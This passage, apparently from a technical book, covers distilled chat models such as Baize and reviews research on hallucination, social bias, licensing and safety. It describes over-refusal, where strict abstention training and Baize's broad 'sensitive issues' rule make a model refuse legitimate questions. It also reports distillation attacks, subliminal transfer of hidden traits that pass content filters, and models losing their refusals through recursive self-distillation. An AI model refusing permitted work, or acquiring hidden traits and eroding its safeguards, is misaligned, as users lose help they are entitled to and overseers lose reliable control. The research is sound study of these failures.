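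Companies now distil on a scale that the 2023 study could not have tested. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) states that three Chinese laboratories generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that these could contain 150 to 400 billion tokens, at least a thousand times the largest imitation set of 2023. According to the article, the benefit will probably be uneven, and training on some teachers' outputs unexpectedly makes a student worse.

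The 2023 study was therefore too pessimistic about reasoning and programming. It had allowed that imitation might work with an enormous and more varied dataset, which is roughly what happened, though the newer students also started from much better models than LLaMA. Its finding about facts has held up better. Yao and colleagues tested five distilled reasoning models on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA, and all five averaged lower than the models they were built from. Four lost between 0.4 and 2.8 points, while the one based on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 35.2% to 25.6%. DeepSeek-R1 itself, which was trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning, scored higher than DeepSeek-V3 on both sets. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) also found more hallucination in models distilled from R1, on three other benchmarks.

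Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, tested the learning of skills and knowledge separately. They trained one teacher on 809 questions about facts from 2026 and another on competition mathematics. A student then learned from each teacher by on-policy distillation, using answers it had written itself. The mathematics teacher raised the student's score from 17.4% to 23.9%. The facts teacher scored 84.6% on the questions it was trained on, but its student's score fell from 11.3% to 9.6% after practising on the same questions.

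They traced the failure to how distillation compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's. On-policy distillation usually minimizes the reverse KL divergence, which weights each error by the student's probability for the token, so the student rarely learns a fact it would almost never have guessed. Suppose the student gives the correct next token a probability of 0.1% and the teacher gives it 99%, and each spreads the rest evenly over nine other tokens. Forward KL, which weights errors by the teacher's probabilities, then pushes the correct token's score up about 86 times as strongly as reverse KL does.

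In a synthetic version of the experiment, the facts were random tables, which the student could learn only by memorizing. Switching from reverse to forward KL raised recall of the new tables from 11% to 54% for Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 94% for Gemma-2-2B. Ordinary SFT on a teacher's text resembles forward KL, so it can teach facts too. But the tables had only 500 new entries, and the training covered them intensively. General conversations involve far more facts, most of which come up only once.

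### Training on facts the model does not know

If SFT does teach a model new facts, it may damage the model's knowledge of old ones. Gekhman and colleagues tested this with PaLM 2, a base model from Google. They asked it each question ten times, with a different set of solved examples each time, and collected the most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones from each attempt. If all 170 answers were wrong, they labelled the fact unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

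The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on separate test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and up to that point they did almost no harm. With further training the model learned them and its test accuracy fell. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

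Here *k* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and *u* is the same share for unknown facts. If half of the examples are unknown, the predicted fall from learning all the unknown ones is about 4 points. The measured fall for such a dataset was from 43.0% to 38.8%.

The damage was greatest when every training example was unknown to the model. Accuracy on the facts it had known best then fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. But training only on the best-known facts gave 40.5% accuracy on the whole test, lower than the 43.6% from training only on facts that the model had answered correctly some of the time.

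Baize v1's 13B model was trained for a single pass over its dialogues, so it probably learned few of the facts from ChatGPT that were new to it and had little of this damage. Training for many passes over a small dataset is riskier.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect with newer models. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, and its accuracy on other facts it had known before training fell about 15 points from its peak. Training on known facts alone caused no such fall.

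The two studies explain the damage differently. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns a general habit of answering without a basis. Their evidence is that training on some kinds of unknown facts, such as where a place is, also lowered accuracy on other kinds, such as who founded a company.

Kaplan and colleagues think that new facts mostly interfere with similar old ones. They taught a model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and some with random codes. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points for realistic names and by at most 4 for codes. A general habit of guessing should have caused similar damage in both cases. In a smaller test with 10,000 places, accuracy fell by 10.3 points for realistic names and 2.1 for codes. Replacing one part of each realistic name with random characters reduced the drop to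 7.2 points, and replacing two parts reduced it to 3.8. This is strong evidence for interference, but it covers only one type of fact, and a habit of guessing could still add to the errors in open conversation.

Real chat data is harder to study because one answer can contain many facts. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split the answers in 3,468 human-written conversations into separate claims and tested whether the base model, Qwen3 4B, could recall each one. It could recall about 79% of the claims that required knowledge. They then trained the model on versions of the data with different shares of known claims and had it write biographies of 500 people.

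| Known share of the factual claims in training | Refusals | Claims supported by Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three versions contained the same 302 examples of refusals, yet only the model trained entirely on known claims learned to refuse often. Some of its higher accuracy comes from declining to write about obscure people. The models trained on 50% and 0% known claims were almost the same, so removing only some of the unknown claims may achieve little.

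### Measuring factuality

Evaluators usually check each claim in a long answer separately. One model splits the answer into short statements, a program retrieves evidence for each, and another model checks whether the evidence supports it. Becker and colleagues used each person's Wikipedia page as evidence for biographies, and Google Search for a second test on 500 varied subjects. Every step can introduce mistakes, particularly when a claim is vague or the evidence is hard to find.

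The way refusals are scored can greatly change the result. In the version of FActScore that Becker and colleagues used, a refusal counts as fully correct, so a model that refuses half the prompts and gets 40% of its claims right on the rest would score 70%. Their most cautious model scored 76.4% on biographies, but it refused 252 of the 500 and averaged about 52% on the others. The number of refusals and the number of supported claims should therefore be reported with the score.

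Short-answer tests are cheaper and easier to check. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, chosen because they were hard for GPT-4. Yao and colleagues used a model to mark the answers because exact matching is too strict. For one TriviaQA question, the reference answer is "Abode of Peace", another name for Brunei, so exact matching would mark "Brunei" wrong.

A useful test also counts "I don't know" separately from wrong answers. In a second version of their half-unknown dataset, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model trained on this version answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The table shows these results as shares of all questions.

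| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original answers | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

The second model's accuracy is 7 percentage points lower, but its rate of wrong answers is 35 percentage points lower. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses more than about a fifth of a point, the second model scores higher. Developers should choose this penalty before testing, based on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

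Baize's gain on TruthfulQA can't replace such tests, because TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, not the less familiar facts on which models tend to guess.

### Reducing errors

Developers can train a model to abstain because it usually has some internal sign of uncertainty. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that models were less confident in invented facts than in ones they had learned. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, the "I don't know" labels also kept long training from reducing accuracy on answered questions, which stayed at 61.8% after 50 passes. The labels have to match what the model being trained doesn't know, as they did in Beam's training.

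Becker and colleagues compared several ways of fitting chat data to the model's knowledge. They trained Qwen3 4B on the same prompts each time and changed only the answers.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original human answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| The base model's own answers | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| The base model's own answers, checked against Wikipedia | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
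| Human answers without claims the model finds improbable | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Human answers without claims the model cannot recall | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

These results are again for 500 biographies. The model's own answers didn't help, since they include its own errors. SDF may have the same problem, because its judge chooses among the student's answers without looking anything up. Removing improbable claims kept nearly all of the useful information and raised accuracy by 9 points, which makes it the best choice for a general chat model. The strictest method, in the last row, suits uses where a wrong answer is much worse than none.

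Strict training also makes a model refuse questions it could answer. In one test, half of the questions contained an invented concept and half were answerable. With the strictest method, the model refused 79% of the questions about invented concepts, up from 51%. It also refused about 47% of the answerable questions, up from 24%, as calculated from the published precision and recall. It refused 30 of the 541 prompts in IFEval too, mostly requests for creative writing, which gave it little opportunity to make factual errors.

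Kaplan and colleagues reduced forgetting without removing any facts, by adding a penalty that kept the model's token probabilities close to those of an earlier copy of itself. This cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the penalty. Training only the attention matrices also prevented most of the forgetting, but the model learned almost no new facts. On 15,000 Alpaca examples, factual accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary SFT, 1.7 with the penalty, and 0.9 with attention-only training. Compared with ordinary SFT, the penalty also made the model slightly better at following instructions, while attention-only training made it slightly worse.

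Preference pairs can also target factual errors. The student writes several answers to a question, and a program checks the claims in each. In each pair of answers, the one with the larger share of supported claims becomes the preferred answer. The two answers should contain similar numbers of claims, or the student may learn to make fewer claims.

General preference training can also help. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, Becker and colleagues found that the share of supported claims in biographies rose from 30.7% after SFT to 45.7% after DPO and 51.8% after reinforcement learning. Refusals rose from 9 to 200 to 229 over the same stages. On the test with more varied subjects, where the model refused far less, the share barely changed, so much of the gain on biographies probably came from refusing more often.

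None of these methods gives a model facts that appeared after its training. Retrieval does, by searching for relevant text and adding it to the prompt. Becker and colleagues consider retrieval, or further training on large amounts of plain text, better than SFT for adding knowledge. The retrieved text has to be available when the model answers. Gekhman and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used retrieval only to write better training answers, and the model trained on them became less factual, probably because they contained facts that were new to it. Even with the right text in its prompt, a model can misreport it. Becker and colleagues cite work that reduced this problem by removing training examples whose answers departed from the supplied text.

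## Social bias and copied safety behaviour

Even a factually accurate model can have a social bias, meaning that its answers vary with gender, ethnicity, religion or another group trait that should make no difference. For example, it might suggest a lower salary for a woman than for an equally qualified man. Xu and colleagues warned that Baize might produce toxic language and stereotypes, but published no measurement of either.

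### Where bias enters

The base model learns associations from its training text, such as nurses with women and engineers with men, and later training may only hide them. The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which drew mostly white men when users asked for a CEO. OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which varied the pictures but left the model's bias in place. The paper recommends tracking bias during base-model training, when developers can still rebalance the data. A small project can't do that with a model it has downloaded, but it can test several base models for bias before choosing one.

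Seeds affect which people appear in the dialogues and in what roles. A question from Quora or Stack Overflow may contain a stereotype, and Baize's self-chat template contained no instruction for the assistant to challenge it.

Neutral prompts don't prevent bias, because the teacher model fills in the missing details from its own associations. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, had models write professional biographies as training data. Some prompts deliberately introduced bias, while others had no gender cues and made no attempt to balance men and women. The neutral prompts led to the largest disparities when the trained model recommended people for jobs.

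The same experiment shows how a student picks up bias from generated text. The researchers mixed the biased biographies with human-written ones, in shares from 5% to 50%, and used the mixture to fine-tune the model that had written the biased ones. At every share, the model became better at identifying men's professions and worse at identifying women's. It also recommended higher salaries for both men and women, with a larger increase for men. Because the bias was mostly deliberate, these results don't show how much bias ordinary ChatGPT dialogues would pass on.

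Finally, a judge can reward bias. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and could systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting them to adopt a group's preferences did not solve the problem. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) found an inconsistent relationship between reward models' benchmark scores and their social behaviour. Some models avoided certain stereotypes while reinforcing others, which an average score can hide.

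In SDF, ChatGPT ranked Baize's answers using instructions that did not mention stereotypes or harm, so a detailed answer that relied on a stereotype could have ranked first.

### Baize's guardrails

Baize learned to refuse by imitating ChatGPT. Xu and colleagues did not use human feedback to suppress harmful answers, but Baize's standard prompt also included a statement that the assistant always declines to engage with "unethical, controversial, or sensitive issues".

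The Baize paper includes responses to two harmful requests, one asking which poison to use on a neighbour's dog and the other asking what to do with a stolen iPhone. Alpaca named a poison and recommended selling the phone. Baize did neither, and the 7-billion-parameter Baize v2 suggested talking to the neighbour or having the dog trained. Two examples are far too few to estimate a refusal rate, because a model that complied with half of all harmful requests would still have a one-in-four chance of refusing both.

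The tests also used the standard prompt, so they can't separate what Baize had learned from the effect of the instruction in that prompt. Anyone who downloads the weights can delete the instruction, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this could remove the guardrails. The learned safety behaviour may be weak, because most questions on Quora and Stack Overflow are harmless and ChatGPT probably had few reasons to refuse while writing the dialogues.

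The instruction is also very broad. A question about contraception or workplace discrimination could count as sensitive, so a model that followed the instruction strictly would refuse legitimate questions.

### Fairness collapse

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) tested whether repeated training on synthetic text increases social bias before model collapse becomes obvious.

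They used Bias in Bios, a dataset of English biographies labelled by gender and profession. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 of these biographies, with an equal number from each of 28 professions. The model then wrote synthetic biographies, and they trained it on those. They repeated this for five rounds, with new synthetic text each time.

In one version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so only about half of the text was synthetic. In the other, it read three real biographies and then wrote a complete new one.

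To measure bias, the researchers gave the model real biographies and asked it to choose between each person's profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they subtracted the share of women it classified correctly from the share of men. The bias score is the average of these differences after squaring, so gaps in favour of men and women don't cancel out, and a higher score means larger gaps.

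| Training so far | Gap, continued biographies | MMLU, continued biographies | Gap, complete biographies | MMLU, complete biographies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 10.3 | 44.4 | 10.3 | 44.4 |
| Human biographies | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 synthetic round | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 2 rounds | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 3 rounds | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| 4 rounds | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
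| 5 rounds | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

After one round of training on continued biographies, the gap had grown while the MMLU score had barely changed. Accuracy at choosing professions had risen slightly, from 80.1% to 80.8%. A developer who checked only these general scores would have missed the growing gap. By the third round, the MMLU score had clearly fallen too, so measuring the gap would have revealed a problem only a round or two earlier.

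With complete biographies, the gap rose and then fell almost to where it had started. By then the model's MMLU score had dropped to about 25%, which is what guessing would give on questions with four options. The model had lost much of its ability and may have been making more mistakes about everyone, so the fall in the gap probably doesn't mean that it became fairer.

Other measures of bias gave conflicting results. The SoFA score, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to stereotypes about different groups, doubled from 0.51 to 1.02 over the five rounds with continued biographies. CrowS-Pairs uses pairs of nearly identical sentences and measures the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence. That share rose from 57.8% to 61.3% after one round but fell to 55.6% by the end.

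The researchers also report that perplexity, a measure of how hard text is for the model to predict, improved from 16.1 to 10.6, but they measured it on each round's training data. Synthetic text is usually easier to predict, so the lower score is weak evidence that the model was improving.

Another set of runs did not carry the trained weights from one synthetic round to the next, but still used the latest model to write the next dataset. The gap ended at 17.9 for continued biographies and 18.9 for complete ones. In the complete-biography runs, accuracy at choosing professions rose to 81.8% and MMLU fell only to 37.3, so these runs are stronger evidence for hidden bias than those in which the model largely broke down. The results also show that restarting from older weights does not prevent the problem if the new data is biased.

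The experiment used one small model and one kind of text, and no judge selected the best outputs. Training on human biographies alone also raised the gap by 2.9, slightly more than the first round on continued biographies did. A single round of SDF on varied questions could have a much smaller effect. Ulmer and colleagues warned that fine-tuning a model on its own dialogues could amplify its biases, but did not measure this either.

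### When synthetic data lowers bias

Synthetic data doesn't always increase bias. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-2b-it 50 instructions about occupations and had it write five new ones from each. They repeated this twice with the new instructions, ending with 6,250. They ran the experiment with low, medium and high levels of gender bias in the original 50.

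One measure used embeddings to find instructions that were much closer in meaning to typically male or typically female examples. Their share rose from 8.0% to 10.9% in the low-bias set and fell from 27.3% to 20.3% in the high-bias set. The researchers conclude that the data moves towards a level of bias characteristic of the model. But a second measure, which counted stereotyped pairings of pronouns and occupations, rose from 20.0% to 34.2% in the low-bias set and barely changed in the high-bias set. In the medium set, one measure fell by 26% while the other rose by 24%.

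They then added gender-swapped versions of the instructions, such as one about a male nurse or a female engineer. To estimate the effect on later models, they trained simple classifiers to predict gender associations from the instructions' embeddings. The average bias score fell by 91%, from 0.207 to 0.018. Removing strongly stereotyped instructions lowered it by only 7% on average but doubled it in the medium-bias set.

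Swapping is promising because it adds the missing examples without discarding useful ones. However, the 91% figure is easy to overrate, because balancing the genders makes gender harder to predict almost by design, and the researchers did not train a language model on the balanced data.

In *Debias It Yourself* (2026), a model writes stereotyped sentences about a range of identities, then writes a three-step response to each that applies a chosen method for reducing bias. Developers can use the sentences as training inputs and the responses as targets.

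Li, Chen and colleagues found that mixing in 10% or 20% culturally biased text generally improved performance on tasks indirectly related to the bias, such as detecting hate speech. Performance fell on directly related tasks, such as detecting misogyny. In stories, the share of negative adjectives fell for Spanish characters but rose for Arabic ones at higher shares of biased text, so an average over all groups would partly hide the harm.

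### Subliminal learning

Developers can remove stereotypes they can see, but a student model may also acquire a trait from data that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment and repeat much of it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

The researchers gave a teacher model a system prompt telling it to love cats, then asked it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They filtered out any answer that contained more than numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a student model on the remaining answers without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats more often than it had before fine-tuning.

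In the original experiments, this worked when teacher and student came from the same base model but not when the two models had started training from different random weights. A simplified version of the theory shows why. Suppose the teacher is the base model plus a small change in its weights, Δ. Its outputs then change by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a matrix that describes how each output responds to each weight. A student that starts from the same base model and learns to match these outputs, using a squared-error loss, changes its own weights in the first step by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the two changes is

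Δᵀ(η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the training text is about. A student that starts from a different base model has a different *J*, so the argument doesn't apply.

In a follow-up, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a shared base model helps but isn't necessary. They trained small Pythia and OLMo base models on numbers generated by teachers that preferred a certain animal, and compared these students with controls trained on numbers from teachers without the preference. The table shows how many students preferred the animal more than every control did, and the median increase in its probability among those students.

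| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models therefore occurred but was usually weak. In Pythia, the strongest transfer often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

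The two 2026 papers differ on whether the effect requires LoRA. Nief and colleagues found that it peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues produced it with full fine-tuning in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. LoRA therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may matter more in the 7-billion-parameter chat model that Nief and colleagues mainly studied.

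A test could also miss an acquired trait if it doesn't use the system prompt from the student's training. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a student's rate of naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with that prompt, but only to 12.9% without it.

Baize and its teacher, ChatGPT, had different base models, so any hidden transfer through ChatGPT's text was probably small compared with what the dialogues expressed openly. On-policy distillation may carry more risk. Tang and colleagues used it to pass on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, despite screening the text for references to bears. These experiments tested harmless preferences, so they don't show how readily a social bias would spread this way.

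### Losing refusals through self-distillation

A model can also lose its safety behaviour while training on its own safe answers. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) studied the newer kind of self-distillation, in which the teacher is the same model with feedback in its prompt. After each update, the new model becomes the teacher for the next step.

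In the most realistic version, the researchers trained Qwen3 14B on 20 harmful requests that it initially refused or answered safely. Qwen3 8B played a friendly user who was either enthusiastic or practical. They told this simulated user to accept refusals and not to encourage compliance, and it praised the model's first refusals.

They tested the model on SORRY-Bench, which has 440 other unsafe requests. Compliance rose from 31% to up to 64% when the teacher wrote the training answers and up to 55% when the student wrote them. On StrongREJECT, which scores how harmful the answers to 313 requests are, the average score was as high as 41%. These are closer to worst cases than typical results, because the researchers reported results from the point in training with the highest combined score on a validation set. They excluded models that had begun to produce too much nonsense.

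Random harmless prompts did not cause the problem in preliminary tests, but mixing them with the harmful ones did not prevent it. In related experiments, models stopped refusing requests but maintained their performance on mathematics and instruction following, so general benchmarks would not have revealed the change.

The researchers suggest that feedback slightly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens, where a model often begins to refuse or comply. Each update starts from the already changed model, so small shifts can add up. They found the largest changes in those first tokens, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

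This does not directly test SDF, which used a single round, an outside judge and mostly ordinary questions. But SDF could weaken refusals in a different way, because a judge that favours helpfulness and detail may rank a harmful answer above a short refusal. The safest choice is to leave harmful requests out of general feedback rounds and train refusals separately, with a judge whose instructions define a good refusal.

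### What to test and when

*Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that distillation can change a model's social bias in ways that standard performance scores do not show. A small project can run the following tests at each stage.

| Stage | Bias tests | Refusal tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, using the probability of each option | A sample of harmful requests in a simple chat format, as a baseline |
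| After SFT | The same tests, plus comparisons of matched job candidates | SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT, plus harmless requests on sensitive subjects |
| After each feedback round | All of the above, with the same settings | All of the above, with the same settings |

BBQ is a multiple-choice test with an "unknown" option. In its ambiguous questions, the passage doesn't contain the answer. For example, it might mention a grandfather and a grandson and ask which of them is bad with phones. As *Fairness Mediator* (2025) explains, its bias score runs from −100% to 100%, and positive scores mean that errors tend to follow stereotypes. For ambiguous questions, the score works out as

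(stereotyped answers − answers against the stereotype) / all questions

If a model answers "unknown" 60 times out of 100, follows the stereotype 30 times and goes against it 10 times, its bias score is 20%. A model that always guessed between the two people could score 0%, so reports should give accuracy alongside the bias score. They should also give results for each group separately, since opposite biases can cancel out.

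BBQ's other questions contain the answer, so a model that still replies "unknown" has become too cautious. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found a similar trade-off in reward models, where avoiding stereotypes more strongly could mean ignoring relevant context.

*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) tests a model's decisions with pairs of equally qualified people who differ only in their demographic group, and a judge records whether the answer favours either one. Reversing the order of the candidates also affected the results, so developers should run every pair in both orders.

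Refusal tests need to run with and without the safety instruction in the system prompt. The difference in results shows how much protection a user could remove by editing the prompt. All other tests should use both the training prompt and an empty one, in case a learned trait appears only with the training prompt. The harmless requests in the refusal tests show whether a low compliance rate comes from good judgement or from refusing too much.

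Small changes may be due to chance. A compliance rate of 31% on SORRY-Bench's 440 requests has a margin of error of about 4 points, and the difference between two models has a margin of about 6 points if their errors are independent. Measuring profession gaps takes even larger samples. If a model is correct for 80% of men and 80% of women, a test with 100 of each will typically show a gap of almost 6 points by chance.

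Developers should compare each new version with the SFT model as well as with the previous round. Three successive 4-point increases in harmful compliance could each look like noise but add up to a 12-point rise. If that happens, developers can return to the last acceptable version and change the prompts or the judge before training again.

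## Checking licences and terms of use

A chat model that does well on every test can still be unusable for its developers' purpose because other people own some of the material used to build it. A project that trains on self-chat has five things to check: the base model's licence, the terms of the teacher's provider, the rights in the seeds, the licence of the generated dialogues and the licence of the code. The strictest of these usually determines what anyone may do with the finished model.

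### Copyright and contract

Copyright lets the author of a work control who copies and adapts it. It binds everyone, including people who have never dealt with the author. A licence is the author's permission to copy or adapt the work, often with conditions.

Variant's *License to Distill*, a legal analysis on an investment firm's website, notes that US copyright protects original works of human authorship. Text that a model wrote with little human direction probably doesn't qualify. Other countries' rules differ.

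A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, but it can forbid things that copyright law allows. A researcher who opens an OpenAI account accepts OpenAI's terms, and if she breaks them, OpenAI can close the account or sue her. A stranger who later downloads her dialogues hasn't agreed to those terms, so to stop him, OpenAI would need a claim that doesn't depend on a contract with him.

Some licences rely on both contract and copyright. Meta required researchers to apply for LLaMA's weights and accept its licence, so those researchers had a contract with Meta. Meta would need to show that it holds copyright in the weights to act against someone who copied them from a third party. It is unclear whether it does, because a training program sets the weights rather than a person.

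### The five layers in Baize

| Layer | What Baize used | Main restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | LLaMA, under Meta's research licence | No commercial use |
| Teacher | ChatGPT, under OpenAI's terms | No developing competing models with its output |
| Seeds | Questions from Quora and Stack Overflow | Depends on each site and dataset |
| Dialogues | Creative Commons BY-NC 4.0 | Credit the source, no commercial use |
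| Code | GNU General Public License (GPL) 3.0 | Anyone who distributes a modified version must share its source code under the GPL |

Xu and colleagues released Baize's weights for research only, following Alpaca's example. The first version was an adapter that contained none of LLaMA's weights. Users had to get those from Meta, and Xu and colleagues made them responsible for complying with Meta's licence.

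The Baize paper limits the model's weights to research use, but Project Baize's page for the 13B model lists the licence as CC BY-NC 4.0, which allows any non-commercial use. A hobbyist could chat with the model for fun under that licence, but not under a research-only restriction. The paper also describes CC BY-NC as allowing research use only, which is narrower than the licence's actual terms. A cautious user would use the weights only for research.

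OpenAI's terms raise a harder question, and the Baize paper's licensing statement omits them. In 2023 the terms already barred customers from using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI. Taori and colleagues had cited this clause as one of their reasons for keeping Alpaca non-commercial. But a non-commercial label doesn't guarantee compliance, because a free chatbot can still compete with ChatGPT. Whether a 7-billion-parameter research model does so is debatable, and the safe course is to ask OpenAI.

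The seeds raise a smaller problem because Stack Overflow's users publish their posts under CC BY-SA, which requires anyone who shares an adaptation to use the same licence. If a dialogue counted as an adaptation of the question that started it, Xu and colleagues could not have added a ban on commercial use. This probably doesn't matter for a one-line question, because copyright rarely protects such short phrases. Using a whole post or article as a seed would be riskier.

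### Falcon-40B-Instruct

The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi soon fine-tuned its base model, Falcon-40B, on a mixture that included Baize's dialogues. It released the result, Falcon-40B-Instruct, under the much looser Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use.

In *Question about Apache 2.0 license*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, the user psinger asked how the Apache 2.0 label fitted with Baize's data and code, which psinger described as GPL 3.0, and with the Alpaca examples they included. Someone replied recommending a Falcon model from OpenAssistant, which they said should perform about as well. Psinger already knew of it but still wanted an explanation because Falcon-40B-Instruct was so popular.

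In a second thread, *Is this model commercially usable?*, AayushShah asked about grey areas in using the model commercially. The person who answered quoted Baize's readme, "Commercial use is strictly prohibited", and concluded that in theory the model was not viable for commercial use. The institute gave no explanation in either thread.

The users' case is weaker than it looks, partly because they cite confusing terms. The GPL allows commercial use, so the readme's ban on commercial use can't come from it. The most likely reading is that the GPL covers the code, while the ban covers the dialogues and the weights, as it does in the paper.

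The institute could also defend its label. It owned the base model, so only the fine-tuning data was in question. A Creative Commons licence matters only where someone needs the copyright holder's permission. If ChatGPT's text has no human author, Xu and colleagues may have had little copyright to license, perhaps only in how they selected and arranged the dialogues. Even if copyright covers the dialogues, a model trained on them may not be a copy or adaptation.

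On the other hand, the institute had to copy the dialogues to train on them, and it then offered the resulting model for commercial use. If that copying needed permission, CC BY-NC didn't give it. No court has ruled on the Falcon case, so both readings remain possible.

A company that relied on the Apache label would bear much of this risk itself. Apache 2.0 covers only rights that the licensor can grant, and it offers no warranty that the work doesn't infringe other people's rights. The list of training data therefore deserves as much attention from downstream users as the model's licence. Psinger and AayushShah could ask their questions only because the institute had published that list.

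### One restricted ingredient

One small component can determine the licence of a whole dataset. For *Human or Synthetic?*, the November 2026 comparison of human and synthetic data at equal cost, for example, the researchers generated more than 105,000 helpfulness conversations and 109,000 summarization examples. They gave the model that wrote each opening message a random persona from the Persona Hub collection.

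Persona Hub's licence, CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, forbids commercial use and requires adaptations to have the same licence ("share-alike"). The researchers plan to release both synthetic datasets under this licence too, for non-commercial research.

| Ingredient | Licence |
| --- | --- |
| Persona Hub (personas for the opening messages) | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B (wrote the conversations) | Llama 3.1 Community License |
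| Qwen3 32B (chose the better answers) | Apache 2.0 |
| HelpSteer3 (human comparisons) | CC BY 4.0 |
| TL;DR and Anthropic HH (human comparisons) | MIT |
| SHP (preferences inferred from Reddit scores) | No formal licence |

The personas are the only input to the synthetic data with a non-commercial licence. A conversation may not count as an adaptation of the persona that prompted it, but following Persona Hub's licence barely restricts an academic group. A company would do better to write its own personas before generating anything, since it would otherwise have to pay to generate all the conversations again.

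Copyright reserves the author's rights by default, so the missing licence in the last row of the table doesn't permit unrestricted use. SHP's creators state that they collected it under the terms of Reddit's API and that users own their posts.

### Shared conversations

Using real conversations can involve more people's rights than using synthetic ones. Xu and colleagues saw an advantage in the ShareGPT conversations used to train Vicuna, since people tend to share answers they are happy with. But they warned that the conversations may contain highly sensitive personal information, and that users may own the copyright in what they typed and possibly in ChatGPT's answers.

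A single conversation could include a user's own question, a colleague's email pasted in for rewriting, a page from a published book and several answers from ChatGPT. The user can give permission only for their own question. Clicking "share" also isn't obviously consent to training, because someone who shares a link with friends may not expect a laboratory to copy the page.

WildChat offered users free access to a chatbot in return for their consent to collect and publish the conversations. This consent gives developers a much better basis for using the data. But it doesn't cover other people whose details appear in the conversations, such as a colleague whose email a user pasted in, so developers still need to search the data for names, addresses and other personal details.

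Developers need to run that search before training. A project can delete a conversation from its own dataset, but it can't recall copies that others have downloaded, and removing what a trained model has memorized is far harder than deleting a file. Self-chat has an advantage here because a simulated user has no private information to expose, but the advantage is smaller if the teacher model repeats private text from its training data.

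### Training data that resurfaces

The Magpie paper left open whether some of the questions its method collects come straight from the chat model's training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) showed that they can.

The researchers needed a model with public training data, so they chose OLMo 2 13B, whose supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set has 939,000 examples. They gave the model the opening of its chat template, let it generate text, and looked for the training example closest to each output.

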